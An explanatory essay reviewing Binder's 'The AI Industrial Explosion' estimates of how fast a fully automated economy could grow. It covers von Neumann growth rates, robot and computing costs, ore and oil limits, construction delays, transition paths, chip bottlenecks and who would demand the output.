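A hypothetical economy has no workers and makes only machines and energy. A machine in a workshop builds one new machine a year, using 10 units of energy. A machine in a power station produces 40 units of energy a year. One machine in ten wears out each year.

Suppose there are 100 machines. If 80 of them are in workshops, they build 80 machines a year and use 800 units of energy, which is exactly what the other 20 produce. Ten machines wear out each year, so the stock grows by 70, a rate of 0.7 a year. New machines start work at once and build others, so growth compounds during the year. The doubling time is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the growth rate, or just under 12 months.

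No other division of the machines gives such fast growth. With 90 in workshops, the power stations produce only 400 units of energy, enough to build 40 machines. With 50 in workshops, there is plenty of energy, but the workshops can build only 50 machines a year.

One can also find the growth rate by adding up the equipment needed to build one machine a year. That takes one machine in a workshop and a quarter of a machine in a power station, or 1.25 machines in total. Dividing 1 by 1.25 gives 0.8, and subtracting the tenth that wears out each year leaves 0.7. The von Neumann growth rate is high if a year's output is large compared with all the equipment used to produce it, including the suppliers' equipment.

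Suppose every machine needs a robot to tend it, and a robot takes a twentieth as much work to build as a machine. The economy then needs 5% more equipment for the same output, and growth falls from 0.70 to 0.66. If robots took ten times as much work to build, growth would fall to 0.43.

### From two industries to 400

With hundreds of industries the arithmetic needs a computer, but the condition is the same:

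(I − A − D)v = gBv

Here v is the mix of goods the economy produces and g is its growth rate. A lists what each industry uses up per dollar of output, B lists the equipment and buildings it must own, and D lists how much of these it must replace each year. I is the identity matrix, so Iv is total output. The left side is the output that remains after running costs and replacements, and the right side is the new capital that every industry needs to grow at rate g. The von Neumann rate is the highest g for which some mix of goods satisfies the equation.

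In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-part series, Binder solves this for 398 US industries. He takes their purchases from the government's 2017 tables and their capital from official estimates of private equipment and buildings. He then adds the public roads, water systems and power plants that industry relies on, which brings the total capital to about $34 trillion.

He then replaces the workers with two further industries, robots and computing. A robot is made from the same kinds of inputs as machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment, in a factory like a car plant. It costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time people. A firm needs roughly $10,000 of equipment, including a share of a data-centre server for the computing, to replace a manual worker who costs $70,000 a year.

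Robots are a small part of the total because workers already use a lot of other equipment. Dividing Binder's $34 trillion by a labour force of 165 million gives roughly $200,000 of capital per worker, about 20 times what the replacement costs. In the fastest-growing mix, robots make up 1.4% of output and data centres 0.5%. Construction makes up 19.5%, and machinery makes up 17.1%, up from 1.1% in today's economy.

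The table shows the growth rate per year as Binder adds one complication after another.

| Assumption added | Current use of equipment | Emergency use | Every hour of the week | Doubling time at emergency use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 10 months |
| Firms pay for robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 12 months |
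| Building takes time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 26 months |

The figure for emergency use comes from a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce in a national emergency, with staff around the clock but normal stops for maintenance. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between that level and running every hour of the week. His main estimate of growth at emergency use is 0.59 a year, or a doubling time of 1.2 years. Forethought also estimated a doubling time of roughly a year by a much cruder method, though it too started from American capital figures.

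This is far faster than today's growth because there is currently little reason to build factories that nobody is available to staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out.

The result isn't specific to the United States. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using tables with only 45 industries, and most of the rates were between 0.39 (Germany) and 0.68 (France). The rate for the United States was 0.54, a little below the 0.61 from the detailed tables. He left the United Kingdom and Ireland out of the average because of problems with their data. He has no comparable figure for China, which makes most of the world's humanoids.

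### More expensive robots and computing

Binder's table suggests that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would slow growth significantly, although he has written that it would not. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, growth at emergency use falls by nearly half, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. At current use, the doubling time rises to 2.1 years. The economy would still grow extraordinarily fast.

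The tenfold case is not especially pessimistic for computing, because OpenAI's chips ran at only about a sixteenth of the speed Binder assumes, and a brain may need far more computation than he allows. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher could slow growth strongly, but he expects them to fall quickly.

Robot bodies seem less likely to cost $300,000, at least for long, given what small humanoids already cost. But the calculation assumes that each robot replaces four people by working nearly all the time. If robots worked at a quarter of human speed, the economy would need four times as many.

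### Ore, oil and electricity

A growing economy has to mine worse and worse ore. Binder models this by raising the equipment that mining needs per tonne. If all mining, including oil and gas, needs five times as much, growth at emergency use falls from 0.79 to 0.50. If it needs 20 times as much, growth falls to 0.17. Oil and gas cause most of the drop. If only copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed 20 times the equipment, growth would still be 0.75.

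Copper is probably the metal that matters most. The ore mined in 1900 was about 2% copper, and today's is about 0.5%. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would take about as much copper as has ever been mined. Binder estimates that the ore would then be about 0.37% copper and need 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne of metal as today. If the economy were ten times its present size, the ore would be about 0.15% copper and need 3.3 times as much.

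At concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms are mostly locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming grains of their own, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would switch to aluminium, which is far more plentiful, long before ore grades fell that low. Most overhead power lines already use it. An aluminium motor is about 1.3 times as large as a copper one with the same output, which would be awkward in a robot's wrist but acceptable in most factories.

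An oil shortage would be harder to avoid. People have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Binder estimates that building a second copy of the economy's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that an economy five times today's size would need more oil than there is. Gas would last for several more doublings and coal for longer still, but burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate.

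Doubling the capital that mining needs is also meant to cover a switch to cleaner energy, but Binder's direct calculation of that switch gives much lower growth. An all-electric economy would grow at 0.50 a year on nuclear power, and at 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, using costs projected for 2030. Neither figure includes construction delays. The delays in the main estimate would reduce the solar figure to roughly 0.40, for a doubling time of about 21 months. Four hours of storage also doesn't last through the night. The 1.2-year doubling time therefore seems to apply to an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels. Binder says that without them the doubling time would be closer to two years than one.

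### How much construction delays matter

A factory that takes two years to build ties up steel and machinery that could have been producing something else. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a simple formula for the cost of this. If an economy would grow at a rate k without delays, and new capital starts work only after a wait of τ years, the growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ)

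In the economy of machines and energy, ignoring wear, k is 0.8 and the doubling time is about 10 months. If each new machine had to wait six months before starting work, growth would fall to 0.59 and the doubling time would be 14 months. A wait of two years would reduce growth to 0.38 and lengthen the doubling time to 22 months. The doubling time increases by less than the wait because the existing machines keep working.

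Better machines increase growth much less when delays are long. If each machine could produce twice as much, growth would double without delays, but with a two-year delay it would rise only from 0.38 to 0.54.

Binder's main estimate assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials arrive throughout construction, so a six-month average wait corresponds to a building that takes about a year to build. That is faster than most factories are built now but slower than Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days. Even if buildings took four years, with an average wait of two years, growth at emergency use would be about 0.48 a year before allowing for mining, and the economy would double in about 17 months.

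In an economy that had been growing quickly for a while, long waits for permits and grid connections would do less damage than the same time spent on construction. A company that knows it will need a grid connection in five years can apply now, and the application ties up hardly any materials. These waits would do much more damage at the start, before anyone had applied, and a refusal would be worse than a delay.

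### Getting from today's economy to the fastest mix

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes far too few machines. Suppose the economy of machines and energy starts with 50 machines in workshops and 50 in power stations. It grows fastest by putting every new machine in a workshop until the workshops need all the power, which takes 1.4 years. Meanwhile, generating capacity shrinks slightly because nobody replaces worn-out power stations. Generating capacity reaches twice its original level after 2.6 years and then doubles again in one year.

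Binder offers a simple formula for how long an automated sector would take to match the rest of the economy. The sector reinvests everything it makes, so its capital K grows at the von Neumann rate g. The outside economy also contributes a share s of its output Y each year:

dK/dt = gK + sY

If the sector starts from nothing and Y stays constant, then after t years

K = (sY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled once the sector produces as much as the outside economy. If that takes capital worth κ years of output, the time needed is

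T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gκ/s)

The United States invests about 13% of its output in physical capital. With g at 0.59 and κ at 3, contributing all of that to the automated sector would double total output in 4.5 years. The doubling would take 8.8 years if the contribution were 1% of output, and 12.7 years if it were 0.1%. Cutting the contribution by a factor of 130 less than triples the time, because most of the sector's growth comes from its own output. Small countries or a few rich companies could therefore start such an expansion if others sold them the equipment.

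That condition hides much of the difficulty, because the formula treats all contributions alike. If a country spends less on haircuts, it can't put the savings into machine tools unless factories make enough of them. So Binder also models the transition industry by industry, using a coarser table with 71 industries. In this model, a planner decides each year what to build, while people keep consuming at least as much as today. The planner does best by first building the industries that make machines and switching to the final product near the end. This strategy is almost the same whether the final product is electricity or shoes.

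In this model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts so small. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power stations need a lot of equipment. Binder treats energy as the best single measure of the economy's physical size. The table shows how long energy output takes to double at emergency use.

| Share of output reinvested | Average wait for new capital | First doubling | Second doubling |
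|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Up to 50% | 6 months | 4.3 years | 2.3 years |
| Up to 50% | 1 year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years |
| Up to 30% | 6 months | 5.3 years | 3.2 years |
| Up to 30% | 1 year | 6.7 years | More than 3.3 years |

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years, and the second roughly half that. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would save a few months at most, because people live in most of them or need what they produce.

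His estimate for the first doubling looks somewhat optimistic, given today's long waits for transformers and gas turbines. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that making a transformer takes only about three months and that the rest of the wait is time in a queue. Ignoring the queue is reasonable for an economy that has been growing for a decade, but the queue would still exist in the first few years, so the rows with a one-year wait may be more accurate for that period.

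The model's robot population passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth, if factories run at emergency levels. These figures leave out construction delays. Binder notes that the early growth broadly matches Denain and Rivière's forecasts for a surge in demand. But the coarse table groups gears with all other machinery, so it would not show a shortage of planetary reducers, which Denain and Rivière found to be the scarcest part.

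### Changing how things are made

So far Binder has assumed that automated factories use the methods of 2017. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* he lets the methods change but assumes no new inventions. He estimates that the growth rate would be between 1 and 2 a year, which corresponds to a doubling time of four to eight months.

The most certain part of the gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices, payroll departments and drivers' cabs. With this change and faster construction, growth is 0.88 a year. AI could also run average plants more like the best ones, and firms could use more robots and less specialised machinery. Manufacturers could make equipment cheaper and less durable, since a machine that lasts 30 years spends most of its life as a negligible part of an economy that doubles every year. All these changes together bring growth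 to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

Binder also calculates how fast the economy could grow if industries could use older production methods. American factories in 1947 used more workers and less equipment per tonne of steel than they do now. That was expensive with human workers, but could save money if the workers were cheap robots. He finds 97 industries whose products can be compared with those of at least some earlier years, and lets each use the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. Combined with most of the other changes, this raises growth to between 1.69 and 1.84.

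These higher figures are much less reliable than those based on 2017 methods. Steel of 1947 quality may not be good enough for a 2026 gearbox. Binder acknowledges that the limits on how flimsy equipment could become are an AI model's engineering guesses, not measurements. He also assumes that AI eliminates all time spent on regulation and cuts construction to the fastest times yet demonstrated.

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers better technology for producing energy. Today's utility-scale solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce the electricity needed to build more of it, counting the whole supply chain, whereas machine tools take about a month to replace themselves. He then sketches a solar panel that is little more than a plastic film, rolled out on the ground and built to last one year. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines,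 the system would take about ten days to generate as much energy as it took to make its materials. Allowing for factories and delays, it could double in about 16 days.

The design relies on perovskite solar cells, which are promising but have not yet been manufactured on the necessary scale. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above the world's present power use. Even if the design worked perfectly, the economy would not double every 16 days. Binder calculates that completely free energy would raise the growth rate under current technology only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Something else would then limit growth, and he thinks robots, vehicles and chips are likely candidates because their supply chains are so long.

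### What the tables leave out

All of these results assume full automation, meaning that robots can do every job in the industries that matter, from the first day and at a known price. Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth largely because they assume people will keep doing some essential tasks. Their equations are compatible with Binder's, but they disagree with him about what machines will be able to do. Binder himself regards the usual forecast of slow growth as an implicit forecast that full automation won't happen, which may be right.

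The person who reposted the podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows that such an expansion is possible but shows very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because one can calculate the fastest possible growth without knowing whether anyone will pursue it.

Measuring in dollars instead of tonnes and kilowatt-hours would not affect the growth rate if every industry made a single product, because changing the product's price would change only the entries in the tables. But each industry makes many products. A dollar of machinery in the table is an average of lathes, pumps and equipment for making chips, in the proportions Americans bought in 2017, and an economy in which machinery was 16 times as large a share of output would buy a different mixture. Coarser tables have tended to give lower growth rates,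 so the averaging may make Binder's estimates too low overall, but it can also hide a product that is very hard to expand.

The tables leave out land and assume that the thousandth power station costs the same as the first. This is reasonable for a factory on a plain, but less so for a port or a dam. The tables also leave out skills, although somebody has to train the first robots and build the first factories, and construction workers are already scarce where data centres are being built.

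The planner in the transition model knows exactly what every industry will need for years ahead and, unlike a maker of gas turbines, doesn't have to worry that the boom will end. If investors became convinced that automation would spread everywhere, they might take more risks, but they would also build some of the wrong things.

The calculation also leaves out trade. It treats the United States as a closed economy that makes everything by American methods, including goods it now mostly imports, such as rare-earth magnets. A closed economy is the right assumption for the world as a whole, and the similar results for other rich countries are reassuring. But a single country cut off from its suppliers would probably grow much more slowly in the first few years than the model implies.

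### Could chip factories hold everything back?

The most specific objection concerns advanced chips. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that only one company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine costs about $300 million and weighs 180 tonnes. Chipmaking also involves thousands of steps that interact in ways nobody fully understands, so even a very capable AI would have to run real wafers through the factory to see where defects appear and learn how to avoid them.

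Binder, again writing as djbinder, answers that chips would be only a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by having a larger chip industry. Suppose a chip factory takes three years from order to full production, in an economy that doubles every 1.2 years. Builders would have to start factories for an economy 5.7 times as large as the current one. That would be unworkable for construction as a whole, but manageable for an industry that takes up a percent or so of output.

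This works once the economy is growing steadily. It is weaker for the transition, because a small industry can stop everything else if nothing can replace it, and more money can't immediately give ASML's suppliers ten years of experience. Binder allows that he may be missing a chip bottleneck because it is hidden inside a larger industry. The 71-industry table probably would hide such a bottleneck.

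Chips seem unlikely to limit the first few years of robot production. On Binder's figures, 20 million robots would need about 670,000 servers, and memory makers can already supply enough for about 2 million servers a year. But digital workers in offices would compete for the same servers, and if chips ran at a sixteenth of their top speed, the robots would need more than 10 million servers. By the eighth year, with hundreds of millions of robots, chip production would have to be many times larger than it is now.

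Manufacturers could also make older kinds of chips, which don't need ASML's most advanced machines but use more silicon and electricity to do the same work. If this made computing ten times as expensive, growth would be at least 0.46, the rate Binder finds when robots also become ten times as expensive. A shortage of the best chips might therefore slow the expansion considerably without stopping it.

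### Who would want so much?

An economy growing at the von Neumann rate produces almost nothing that people consume. It makes machinery to make more machinery, and it's reasonable to ask who would pay for that, since consumers need only so many new goods such as cars.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double more than three times before reaching that level, even if people thought of nothing new to want. An economy could also consume half of its output and still double every 20 months, with the supply of consumer goods doubling at the same rate. But poor people can't buy goods without an income, and full automation would take away the wages that most of them live on. Whether their needs became demand would depend on who owned the machines and how governments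 taxed them.

Competition between countries could keep investment high even if consumers had enough. In one of Binder's examples, two countries start out equal and each could grow at 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half. After two years the first produces about twice as much as the second, and could use that capacity to make weapons. Governments that feared each other would therefore have a reason to keep building factories long after their citizens had stopped wanting more goods. Private firms would have less reason to do so, since a factory that makes machines for other factories earns a profit only if somebody eventually buys the final goods.
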